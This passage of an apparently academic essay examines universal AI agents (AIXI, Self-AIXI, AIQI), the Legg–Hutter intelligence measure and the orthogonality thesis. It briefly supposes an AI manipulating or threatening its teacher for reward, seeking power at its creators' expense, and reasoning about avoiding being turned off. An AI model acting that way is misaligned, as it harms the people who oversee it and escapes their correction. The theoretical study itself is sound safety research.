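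Whether these agents have different goals depends on what counts as the goal. If the goal is the task that the reward tracks, it is the laboratory's goal, and the example shows that one agent can learn many tasks. If the goal is what the agent pursues for its own sake, both agents have the same final goal, reward, and treat coins only as a means to it. The second reading fits the equation better. Hutter's 2012 article suggests that a robot controlled by AIXI might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. An agent that cared only about coins would have no reason to do that unless it expected the teacher to hand over coins.

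In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) likewise say that AIXI represents only agents that maximize an external reward signal, not agents with arbitrary goals. AIXI is therefore a single agent that learns its task rather than a family of agents with one for each goal, so it cannot prove the orthogonality thesis as it stands.

AIXI is still enough to answer some inevitabilists. Anyone who thinks that every capable agent will come to value all sapient life has to explain how AIXI would do so. Unlike the exhaustive planner, AIXI learns, but even reading all of moral philosophy would change only which environment programs remain consistent with its observations, not the sum of rewards it maximizes. AIXI doesn't rule out the view that self-reflection changes an agent's goals, because its hypotheses describe only its environment. It also doesn't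 count against the view that all capable agents end up pursuing reward, since it pursues reward itself.

The obvious way to turn AIXI into a family of agents is to replace the sum of rewards in its equation with some other utility function on histories. Wyeth and Hutter work out how to do this for a wide class of functions, partly out of concern for safety. They argue that AIXI might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards the creators chose, so people may want agents whose goals a user can specify directly.

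### Self-AIXI

The reward sum in square brackets can be replaced because AIXI's predictions are separate from its goal. Its programs predict both observations and rewards, and the search then finds the actions with the highest expected reward. An agent can be universally competent without this design, since later universal agents have dropped first the search and then the model of the environment.

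AIXI plans the rest of its life in every cycle, then discards the plan when the next percept arrives. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent called Self-AIXI to reduce this waste. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of hypotheses about the environment and adds a self-model, which is a mixture of hypotheses about its own policy. For each possible action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate, and the self-model learns from that choice, so each small improvement in behaviour feeds into later estimates. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, because people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

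Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, assuming, roughly, that the agent does not do much worse after actions it would not normally take than after its usual ones. They conjecture that this assumption holds except in exotic cases.

The lever machine shows how Self-AIXI can fail to explore. Suppose a new Self-AIXI has two moves and predicts that its second will be random. The second move is worth about 0.62 on average whatever it does first, because a random choice doesn't use what it has learned. Pulling the left lever is worth 0.8 + 0.62 and pressing the button is worth 0.85 + 0.62, so it presses the button, whereas AIXI would have explored. Over a longer life it could get stuck pressing the button, since each press raises the probability its self-model assigns to pressing again.

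Occasional random moves would free it, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that adding them makes Self-AIXI nearly optimal in the limit without the extra assumption. Catt and colleagues also ran computable approximations of both agents. Self-AIXI's did better than AIXI's in three test environments and equally well in two. The result is encouraging for the design, though five environments are only weak evidence of universal competence.

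### AIQI, an agent without a model of its environment

Kim and Lee's own agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), has no model of the environment. Q is the usual symbol in reinforcement learning for the value of an action. AIQI predicts the return from each action it could take, which is the total reward over a fixed number of steps, with later rewards counting for less. The prediction assumes that AIQI will keep behaving as it usually does. AIQI then takes the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally acts at random.

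AIQI, like AIXI, learns from a Bayesian mixture. Its hypotheses are rules that take the history and a possible action and give a probability for each possible return, whereas AIXI's are programs that output observations and rewards. Because the agent finds out the return from an action only after all the rewards that count toward it have arrived, Kim and Lee run several predictors in rotation, so that each one learns the result of its last prediction before it has to make another.

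Their main theorem shows how to set AIQI up for any desired accuracy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. By their formulas, an agent that looks 66 steps ahead, rounds returns down to the nearest thousandth, rotates 104 predictors and acts at random once in every thousand steps will, with probability 1, eventually stay within 0.1 of the best achievable value.

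In the proof, AIQI's predictions gradually become accurate for its own behaviour. It then takes nearly the best action at every step, given how it will behave later, so its behaviour as a whole becomes nearly optimal. AIXI has no such general guarantee. Kim and Lee cite an earlier proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is guaranteed to become optimal to within any margin smaller than a quarter. However, the theorem about AIQI sets no limit on how long it takes to become nearly optimal, and it could take a very long time.

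The theorem also assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the true probabilities of its returns. Those probabilities depend on how AIQI behaves, which depends on its hypotheses, so an ordinary list of programs may not contain a correct hypothesis. Kim and Lee show how to meet the condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. The condition is standard in this field, but it is stronger than AIXI's assumption that the environment is computable.

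### Changing the goal of a trained agent

Suppose the right lever also rings a bell, and the agent has spent years collecting coins from the left one. Its owner now wants it to ring the bell as often as possible. If the agent is AIXI and has tried both levers, its surviving programs already predict the bell, because the sound is part of the observation. If the owner replaces the sum of rewards with a count of rings, the agent will pull the right lever on its next turn.

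Self-AIXI is an intermediate case. Its model of the environment predicts the bell equally well, but its self-model describes an agent that collects coins. Its estimates of its own future will be wrong until it has seen itself ring the bell for a while.

AIQI has no such predictions to reuse, since its hypotheses give only the probabilities of returns in coins. The owner could work out from its stored history what the returns would have been if the bell had brought the reward, and train new predictors on them. But these predictors would show how well each action turns out when followed by the old coin-collecting behaviour. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to become even nearly optimal when it learns from a history that another policy produced, in a setting where a self-optimizing policy exists. To regain its guarantee, AIQI would have to learn from its own experience of being rewarded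 for the bell.

A hypothesis that predicts returns well in a complicated world may have to represent much of that world internally. Kim and Lee claim only that optimality in the limit doesn't require an explicit world model. But even if AIQI's predictors contain the information about bells, the design includes no method for locating it or using it to pursue a new goal.

A universally competent agent therefore does not need a goal that can be replaced while its knowledge is kept. Some arguments for the orthogonality thesis, including Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about titanium cubes, assume that a mind's knowledge and goal are separate in this way. They are separate in AIXI once someone replaces the term in square brackets, but not in AIQI. AIQI is still compatible with the thesis itself, which requires only some capable agent for each goal. It also does not support the inevitabilist claim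 that every capable agent will become moral, because it comes equally close to the best achievable reward whether the reward is for coins, bells or curing diseases.

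## How intelligence is defined and whether orthogonality follows by definition

AIXI earns more reward on average than any other agent, but whether that makes it intelligent depends on how intelligence is defined. Writers in this field usually define it as the ability to achieve goals. A critic may suspect that this makes the orthogonality thesis true by definition, and therefore uninformative about machines.

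### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made this precise by adding up an agent's performance over all computable environments:

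Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over computable environments μ.

Υ is the Greek letter upsilon. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. The sum includes only environments whose rewards never total more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it for a chosen universal machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, as in the universal prior.

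An agent must do well in many environments to get a high score. Deep Blue scores lower than a simple program that records which rewards followed which actions, because Deep Blue can only play chess, which is one fairly complicated environment among many. AIXI gets the highest score.

The weights express a preference for simple hypotheses, which Legg and Hutter defend with a game. A player is shown twenty $10 notes and asked "Yes or no?" about each, getting the note for yes and losing it for no. After twelve rounds, any sensible player will keep saying yes. But a player who says yes in round 13 is shot, while a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing what is most likely to succeed given the evidence, so a test should reward people who expect simple patterns to continue, at least on average. *A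 Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

Legg and Hutter also leave computing resources out of the definition. They point out that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They accept that an absurdly large table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it performed well. AIXI easily qualifies as intelligent under this definition. But some of the definitions they collected, such as Ray Kurzweil's, describe intelligence as making the best use of limited resources, and an agent with unlimited computing power can't demonstrate this ability.

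### An agent that ignores its reward

In Legg and Hutter's approach, a tester uses reward to tell an agent what to achieve, as a trainer does with a dog. They decided against building a goal into each agent, because that would limit it to one goal, and against explaining the goal in words, because many agents would not understand. They acknowledge that using reward fixes the agent's goal "in a sense".

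An agent that does not want reward can therefore get a low score however well it plans. Legg and Hutter only briefly mention agents that try to do badly, but this follows from their formula. Suppose the test allows one pull of a lever and includes only two environments. In the first, which has a weight of 0.75, the left lever brings a reward of 1 and the right lever rings a bell. In the second, which has a weight of 0.25, the right lever brings a reward of 1 and rings the bell, while the left lever does nothing. One agent wants reward and another wants to ring the bell.

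| Agent | Lever | Average reward | Average rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Left | 0.75 | 0 |
| Bell-seeker | Right | 0.25 | 1 |
| Coin-tosser | Either | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Legg–Hutter measure rates the bell-seeker as less intelligent than a coin toss, even though the bell-seeker always gets what it wants. The most extreme case is an agent that uses AIXI's beliefs and search to minimize reward. Leike and Hutter call it AIXI's twin sister and point out that it gets the lowest possible score, which is as hard to get as the highest. The twins have the same beliefs and plan equally well, but the measure puts them at opposite ends of its scale, so it does not measure the kind of intelligence the orthogonality thesis is about.

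To compare agents with different goals, we need a measure that is relative to the goal. The obvious choice is to replace reward with the agent's own utility function *u*:

Υ_u(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · E[*u* | π, μ], where E is the expected value.

Raw scores on this measure are still hard to compare, since 0.9 on an easy goal may be less impressive than 0.3 on a hard one. We can rescale them so that the worst possible policy for a goal gets 0 and the best gets 1. The reward-seeker and the bell-seeker then both get 1, each on its own goal, and the coin-tosser gets 0.5 on either goal.

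The relative measure is narrower than the original. Υ covers every computable way of assigning rewards, so it tests an agent on many tasks in many worlds, while Υ_u tests it on a single task in many worlds. A tester could restore the variety by setting different tasks and rewarding success with whatever the agent values. The bell-seeker, for example, could be given puzzles whose solution rings the bell. If it could solve any such puzzle, it would be intelligent in much the same sense as AIXI.

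### Constant goals and perfect rocks

The charge of triviality is that if intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goal one has, the definition already excludes goals from intelligence. The thesis then resembles the observation that a skilled taxi driver can drive to any address, which tells us little about taxi drivers because "skilled" doesn't specify a destination.

Two degenerate cases strengthen the charge. In the first, *u* assigns every history the same number. Every policy is then optimal, and the rescaled measure is undefined because the best and worst policies have the same score. Legg and Hutter describe a similar case, an extremely complicated environment that always gives the maximum reward, so an agent can score perfectly by doing nothing.

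The second case is a utility function that an observer invents to fit what an object already does. A rock does nothing, so the observer can set *u* to 1 for every history in which the agent does nothing and to 0 for all others. The rock then gets 1 in every environment, and rescaling does not change this score, because an agent that moved would get 0. If perfect achievement of a goal were enough for intelligence, a rock would be as intelligent as AIXI.

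These cases show that a perfect score is little evidence of intelligence unless the goal is demanding. The rock's policy is best in every possible world, so the rock needs no knowledge of the world it is in. The best way to make paperclips varies from world to world, so an agent that makes many of them in most worlds must be able to learn and plan. The rock's utility function also only describes what the rock does. The existence proof should therefore use demanding goals and agents whose behaviour changes when their goals do.

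The charge also overstates what a definition can do. Defining intelligence without reference to goals does not guarantee that a highly intelligent agent is possible for each goal. Dung explains that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent must have particular final goals in order to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He thinks current AI provides some evidence against such a requirement, since engineers can train a system to maximize almost any reward function, including ones that lead a game-playing program to collect points by moving in circles. He leaves open whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could be trained with such a variety of rewards.

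Someone might argue that only an agent that values knowledge for its own sake can become a good scientist. Arbital answers that a paperclip maximizer would do research whenever it expected the results to lead to more paperclips. Anyone who thinks it would do too little research is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does. This seems right for an agent that estimates the value of information well, as AIXI does relative to its own beliefs. It is less certain for a limited agent that cannot tell which research will be useful.

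Yudkowsky wants the orthogonality thesis to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition", so that evidence could refute it. When he says an agent is as tractable as its goal, he counts only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve the goal. So if agents found it especially hard to keep wanting paperclips as they changed, and easier to keep wanting to be nice, he would count that against the thesis.

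### Thick definitions

Some philosophers take the opposite approach and prefer a "thick" definition of rationality or intelligence, under which an agent qualifies only if its goals are reasonable. A paperclip maximizer would then not count as intelligent, however well it planned, and the orthogonality thesis would be false by definition.

Yudkowsky replies that renaming the agent leaves its power unchanged. If it can build Dyson spheres, which are structures that surround a star to capture its energy, people in its way will be no safer if we don't call it "intelligent". This reply is convincing about what such a machine could do, but it does not settle whether the thick definition better describes what people admire when they call someone wise.

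The same reply limits what a defender can gain from a thin definition, since calling the paperclip maximizer intelligent does not make it more powerful. Both sides can avoid the dispute by dropping the word "intelligent" and asking whether an agent that predicts and plans better than any human could have making paperclips as its final goal.

### Instrumental and general intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI depends on switching between two meanings of intelligence. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true when read charitably, but only if intelligence means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow. The first premise concerns general intelligence,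 which resembles human intelligence but exceeds it, and the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

Müller and Cannon consider using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, people who have it can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so it is unclear why a machine with more of it would be unable to give up the goal of making paperclips. If it means purely instrumental intelligence, programs such as AlphaGo already play Go far better than people, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous version would have to consider things outside the game and realize, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a program could think this but could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

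One repair would be to assume that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting on goals. Müller and Cannon object that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor justified this assumption.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal and thinks it might sometimes do so. But it would need a standard for judging a new goal, and its present goal is that standard. A paperclip maximizer that considered preserving ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which would usually be the one it has. Häggström allows for exceptions like those he described with Miller and Yampolskiy, as when a more powerful machine threatens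 to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer changes its goal.

Häggström finds an ambiguity in the question of which thoughts a machine can have, because a machine may be able to consider a claim without being able to conclude that it is true. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false. Similarly, if "better" means "wins more games of Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same. A superintelligent Go player could fully understand the claim that keeping the promise is better and still reject it.

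AIXI supports Häggström on the main point. Its hypotheses include every computable environment, so it is not confined to a narrow domain as AlphaGo is, yet no step in its equation revises its goal. Müller and Cannon cite AIXI as a formalism with no room for such revision. They could deny that it has general intelligence for that reason, but the premise about control does not seem to require the ability to revise goals. A machine that can outmanoeuvre people is hard to control whether or not it questions its goals. However, AIXI shows only that broad thinking and a fixed goal can coexist in some possible agent. Müller and Cannon may still be right that the kinds of machine people build would learn to reflect on their goals as they learned to think more broadly.

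The reply about promises is weaker, because Müller and Cannon would not accept that "better" means "better for winning at Go". Häggström concedes that his argument fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover and will then act on, a combination he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out. The formal constructions do not share this problem, because one can see from the formula that their goals are stable.

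Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of picturing an agent's goal, which may change over time, as tracing a path through the space of possible goals. Such paths can end almost anywhere under the orthogonality thesis, but all end at the same point under the Tall Order. There could also be an intermediate number of endpoints, which would give designers a limited choice of goals.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

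Dung rejects one argument against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that moral reasoning depends on the same abilities as other reasoning, so a machine that is better than people at everything else should also be better at ethics. Dung accepts that such a machine might write the best papers on ethics and give the most reliable answers about what one ought to do. But the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning, and an agent that wants only paperclips has no motive to act on those answers.

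An obvious objection is that people revise their final goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. He adds that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect. The first suggestion is not very convincing, since people have starved themselves for a cause. The second is enough for his purpose, because the thesis does not require human goals to be independent of human intelligence.

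Another argument relies on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Moral realists believe that there are objective moral truths. Moral internalism, in the strong version Dung considers, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. If a superintelligence would know the moral truths, these views seem to imply that it would want to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

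Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and be completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because the professor uses "ought" only to report what other people call right. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

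This has the same form as Yudkowsky's reply to thick definitions, since withholding the phrase "moral judgement" doesn't change what the machine does. An internalist could answer that failing to grasp morality is a real defect of understanding. But unless the internalist can name predictions the machine gets wrong or plans it fails to find, the defect gives no reason to expect a less capable machine.

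The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, removing a machine's moral sensitivity might damage its general problem-solving. This is a claim about how minds develop, so no definition of intelligence can refute it. Dung points out that Railton's suggestion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as stated, since it makes immoral superintelligence unlikely rather than impossible.

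### Bad choices of universal machine

The Legg–Hutter measure and AIXI both depend on the choice of universal machine, which determines the length of every program. This choice matters little for prediction alone, since changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee holds for AIXI. A predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guesses, but an agent that never tries an action may never learn what that action does.

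A "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. Suppose the policy is to press a button that brings a modest reward, although pulling a lever would bring more. The prior assigns a probability of about 99% to the hypothesis that doing anything except pressing the button leads to zero reward forever, and the remaining 1% to AIXI's usual mixture of hypotheses. Both predict the same results from pressing the button, so pressing it never lowers the 99%. The expected reward from trying the lever is at most about 1% of the maximum. As long as the button's expected reward under the usual mixture is more than 1% of the maximum, AIXI will keep pressing it.

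The rigged prior still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as universal. Its machine is not obviously exotic either, since by Leike and Hutter's calculation it needs only about 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime, under which every policy is optimal. A constant utility function would also make every policy optimal, but here the cause is the agent's beliefs instead of its goal.

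These constructions imply that AIXI's intelligence score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if AIXI and the tester use different machines. Conversely, for any computable policy, some machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the highest. Doing nothing is such a policy, so a rock can score close to the maximum even when the measure counts only reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is subjective.

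Pareto optimality does not help, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) described it as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. The proof that every policy meets this condition uses much the same trick as the rock's utility function. If a rival departs from a given policy at some point, there is an environment that leads up to that point and then gives a reward of 1 forever to agents that follow the policy and 0 to those that depart from it. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't be at least as good as the policy in every environment.

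Legg and Hutter recognized in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. The later theorems show only that bad machines exist, which does not refute this expectation, and Leike and Hutter call the machines they construct unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they simulate each other, and it failed because the procedure does not converge. Genewein and colleagues still use the Legg–Hutter score in 2026 as an informal guide to what superintelligence means, while allowing that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

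### What is left of "AIXI is maximally intelligent"

The statement is true if the agent and the tester use the same machine, but nearly by definition, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter designed to reflect AIXI's equations. With different machines, the statement can be false. Leike and Hutter find only trivial or subjective optimality results for AIXI across all computable environments, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

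Some of AIXI's abilities do not depend on this title, such as learning to predict the rewards from its own actions. An agent called BayesExp explores more and has a stronger guarantee. It comes to do as well as possible on average over time in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. But it must take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, since even the best policy may achieve almost nothing from there. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

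The orthogonality thesis does not need a perfect standard of intelligence. It requires a capable agent for each goal, so one reasonable machine is enough, even if bad machines also exist. However, a prior can have the same effect on behavior as a goal. For example, a reward-seeker with a dogmatic prior that breaking a promise brings zero reward would keep its promises as long as it expected enough reward from doing so. A fair construction must therefore choose the machine independently of the goal and keep it fixed as the goal varies.

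With that condition, there is still a substantive claim that does not follow by definition. One can specify a complete method of prediction and planning without specifying its goal, and then give it any of a wide range of demanding goals. For each goal, the method finds the best policy according to its own beliefs. This could have been false if, for example, a predictor with the goal of making paperclips had to make more mistakes than one with the goal of helping people flourish. But the proof that limits a universal predictor's errors does not refer to the predictor's goal.

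The claim concerns the method, and two agents that use the same method can end up knowing different amounts, because an agent's goal affects which actions it takes and therefore what it learns. A paperclip maximizer has reason to study metallurgy and the people who might interfere with it, while an agent that only wants to sit still may learn very little.

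## Which utility functions a universal agent can accept

Replacing the sum of rewards in AIXI's equation with a utility function defines one agent for each utility function. The exhaustive planner could take any function on complete histories because its world ended after a fixed number of steps. But when an agent's life has no fixed end, the equation has no solution for some utility functions.

Others had suggested replacing rewards with a utility function before Wyeth and Hutter. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes the "utility agents" that Laurent Orseau defined in 2011, which have a utility function on histories instead of rewards. Orseau's definition requires the function to be bounded, so its values stay between two fixed numbers. His knowledge-seeking agents, for example, value learning about their environment and need no outside signal of how well they are doing. Mennen's *A utility-maximizing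 varient of AIXI* (2012) discusses a version that replaces the rewards with a single utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter's general theory includes these proposals as special cases.

### Continuity

Wyeth and Hutter allow any continuous utility function with non-negative values. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if later events matter less and less. After the first *n* steps of a history, a range of final utilities is still possible, depending on what happens next. Continuity requires this range to shrink to zero as *n* grows, along every history.

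Discounted rewards give a continuous utility function. If each reward is 0 or 1 and the reward at step *t* is weighted by 2^(−t), the rewards after step 10 add at most about 0.001 to the total. A utility function that is 1 if a bell ever rings and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because even after a million silent steps the utility could still be either. If the agent's life has a fixed length, every utility function is continuous, because the history is complete after the last step.

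If there are finitely many actions and percepts, continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter derive this from the compactness of the space of histories. The argument starts with an infinite sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the highest possible value. There are only finitely many first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share one. Of those, infinitely many also agree on what to do at the second step after each possible percept. Repeating this selection at every step gives a single policy made of the shared choices, which agrees with near-best policies for as many steps as we like. Continuity means that later steps hardly affect utility, so this policy reaches the highest possible value.

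### An agent that always does better to wait

Wyeth and Hutter give an example of a goal with no optimal policy. At each step, the agent can wait or act. If it first acts at step *t*, it gets a payoff of 1 − 1/*t* and nothing for later actions. If it never acts, it gets 0.

Acting at step 2 gives the agent a utility of 0.5, acting at step 10 gives 0.9, and acting at step 100 gives 0.99. Acting one step later always gives slightly more, so no policy is best. If the agent keeps waiting for this reason, it never acts and gets 0, the lowest utility available.

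The utility function here isn't continuous, because however long the agent has waited, its final utility could still be 0 or very close to 1. The argument for an optimal policy therefore fails. The near-best policies act at step 100, step 1,000, step 10,000 and so on. At any given step, nearly all of them wait, so the policy selected from them waits forever.

This is not much of a problem for the orthogonality thesis, which doesn't need a perfect agent for each goal. An agent that commits to acting at step 1,000 gets 0.999, and every bounded goal has policies that get arbitrarily close to the highest possible value. Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but some discontinuous utility functions have one too. For example, if an agent wants a bell to ring at least once and has a reliable button for ringing it, pressing the button is optimal.

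Discounting would also solve the problem, but it would change the goal by putting value on acting early, which the original goal did not. If we multiply the payoff by 2^(−t), the agent should act at step 2, which is worth 0.125, rather than at step 3, which is worth about 0.083.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Some of the programs that serve as AIXI's hypotheses predict correctly for a while and then compute forever without producing another percept. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so the mixture has to include them. The probabilities of all possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, if programs with 10% of the remaining weight produce no next percept, the sum is 0.9. The agent needs some way to value the missing 0.1.

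Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where dying means receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. They prove that an agent that maximizes AIXI's usual sum of discounted rewards treats death exactly like a state in which every later reward is zero. Death has this value because a dead agent adds nothing more to its sum, not because the agent's definition explicitly assigns it.

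Adding the same number to every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent does, because it raises the value of every policy equally. But it does not change the value of death, which stays at zero. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, so that death is the worst outcome. If we subtract 1 from every reward, they range from −1 to 0 and death becomes the best outcome. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death in the first case and seeks it when all rewards are negative. They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, though they admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

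Wyeth and Hutter's theory lets the designer assign a utility to each history that ends early, so the goal explicitly includes the value of death. The utility function must still be continuous, which rules out assigning 1 to living forever and 0 to dying at any point, because death remains possible however long the agent has lived. The designer can therefore penalize death only if the penalty shrinks the later death comes.

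Wyeth and Hutter also interpret the missing probability as ignorance. A program that produces no next percept gives no information about what happens next, so its share of the probability could belong to any continuation. The agent considers every way of distributing this probability and judges each policy by the worst distribution. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, and the two interpretations give the same values.

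They can disagree when zero is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always brings a reward of 1. A risky action brings 2, but half the time the environment stops and no percept arrives. The reward at step *t* is weighted by 2^(−t).

| Policy | Value if stopping means death | Value if stopping means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

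Under the death interpretation, the risky policy earns its reward of 2 at step *t* only if the environment has not stopped, which has probability 2^(−t). The total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + ...) = 2/3. Under the ignorance interpretation, the agent counts on at least 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest possible reward. This guarantees a total of 1, and the chance of getting 2 instead adds 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 1/3. The risky policy is now better, because its worst outcome equals what the safe policy earns.

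The two agents have the same programs, weights and rewards, but one plays it safe and the other takes the risk. A complete description of a universal agent's goal therefore needs a rule for the missing probability as well as the instruction to maximize reward.

It is unclear which rule is right. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth doubts that anyone has sufficiently justified the death interpretation. He and Hutter also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Solomonoff proposed another option, which ignores the programs that have stopped and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1.

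The choice of interpretation may matter less as the agent gains experience. Martin and colleagues prove that, in computable environments, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step shrinks to zero along the path it actually follows. This happens even if the path is dangerous, because an agent can only learn from the dangers it survives. But AIXI can still believe that an untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it, so the choice of interpretation can still matter for such actions.

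### A goal and its opposite

No program can compute AIXI's expected utility exactly, but for some goals a program can approximate it from below. The program produces an endless series of estimates that never decrease and converge to the true value, although nobody can tell how close any given estimate is.

A program can approximate expected discounted reward from below if rewards are never negative and can be zero. The program starts with an estimate of zero and runs all the hypotheses for longer and longer. Whenever a hypothesis produces another percept, the program adds that percept's reward, multiplied by its discount and by the weight of the hypothesis. No reward is negative, so the estimate never goes down.

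Suppose we reverse the sign of every reward, so that a coin brings −1 instead of 1. Each new percept can only lower the estimate, so the program approximates the value from above. Wyeth and Hutter point out that, under the death interpretation, we then typically cannot approximate the value from below. Two agents with the same beliefs can therefore differ in how computable their values are if one wants coins and the other wants to avoid them.

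We could try to avoid this by adding 1 to the reversed rewards, so that a coin brings 0 and no coin brings 1. We can then approximate the value from below again, but this changes the agent's attitude to death. Dying at once was as good as a whole life without coins when the rewards were −1 and 0, but becomes as bad as a life with a coin at every step when they are 0 and 1.

The asymmetry does not favour good goals over bad ones, because it depends on the sign of the rewards and not on what they are for. A reward of −1 whenever someone suffers has the less convenient form, while a reward of 1 for each paperclip has the more convenient one. Still, changing the utility function can change the mathematical properties of the problem as well as the agent's behaviour.

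### Why unlimited paperclips have no expected value

Taken literally, the paperclip maximizer's goal of making as many paperclips as possible, with no upper limit, doesn't work for a universal agent.

Suppose utility is the number of clips on a display that has room for any number. For every positive whole number *m*, the agent's hypotheses include a program that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then displays *m*² clips. These programs differ only in *m*, which takes about log₂ *m* bits to write down, so each has a weight of about *c*/*m* under the universal prior, where *c* is a tiny constant. Each program therefore contributes about *c*/*m* × *m*² = *cm* to expected utility. These contributions grow with *m*, so they have no finite sum, however small *c* is.

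In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, Peter de Blanc (2009) proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. He assumes that the agent's prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can calculate a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities. He also assumes that utility depends only on the agent's percepts, and that a program can find percepts that guarantee a utility above any given number. If utility is unbounded in both directions, expected utility is always undefined.

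De Blanc's proof uses numbers that grow faster than *m*². Let B(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs in some list outputs. No computable function stays above B(*n*) for all large *n*. De Blanc turns each record-setting program into an environment whose utility is at least the number the program outputs. The probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound, so they cannot shrink fast enough to offset the growth in utility. Infinitely many environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum has no finite value.

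The theorem applies to every policy after every history. Making clips and melting down the factory both have infinite or undefined expected utility, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. More experience doesn't help, because there are always programs that reproduce the agent's whole past and then display an enormous number.

De Blanc considers several ways out:

- The agent could consider fewer environments, but then it would no longer be universal.
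- It could have an uncomputable utility function. If utility equals the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's percepts, for example, it is unbounded but has a finite expectation.
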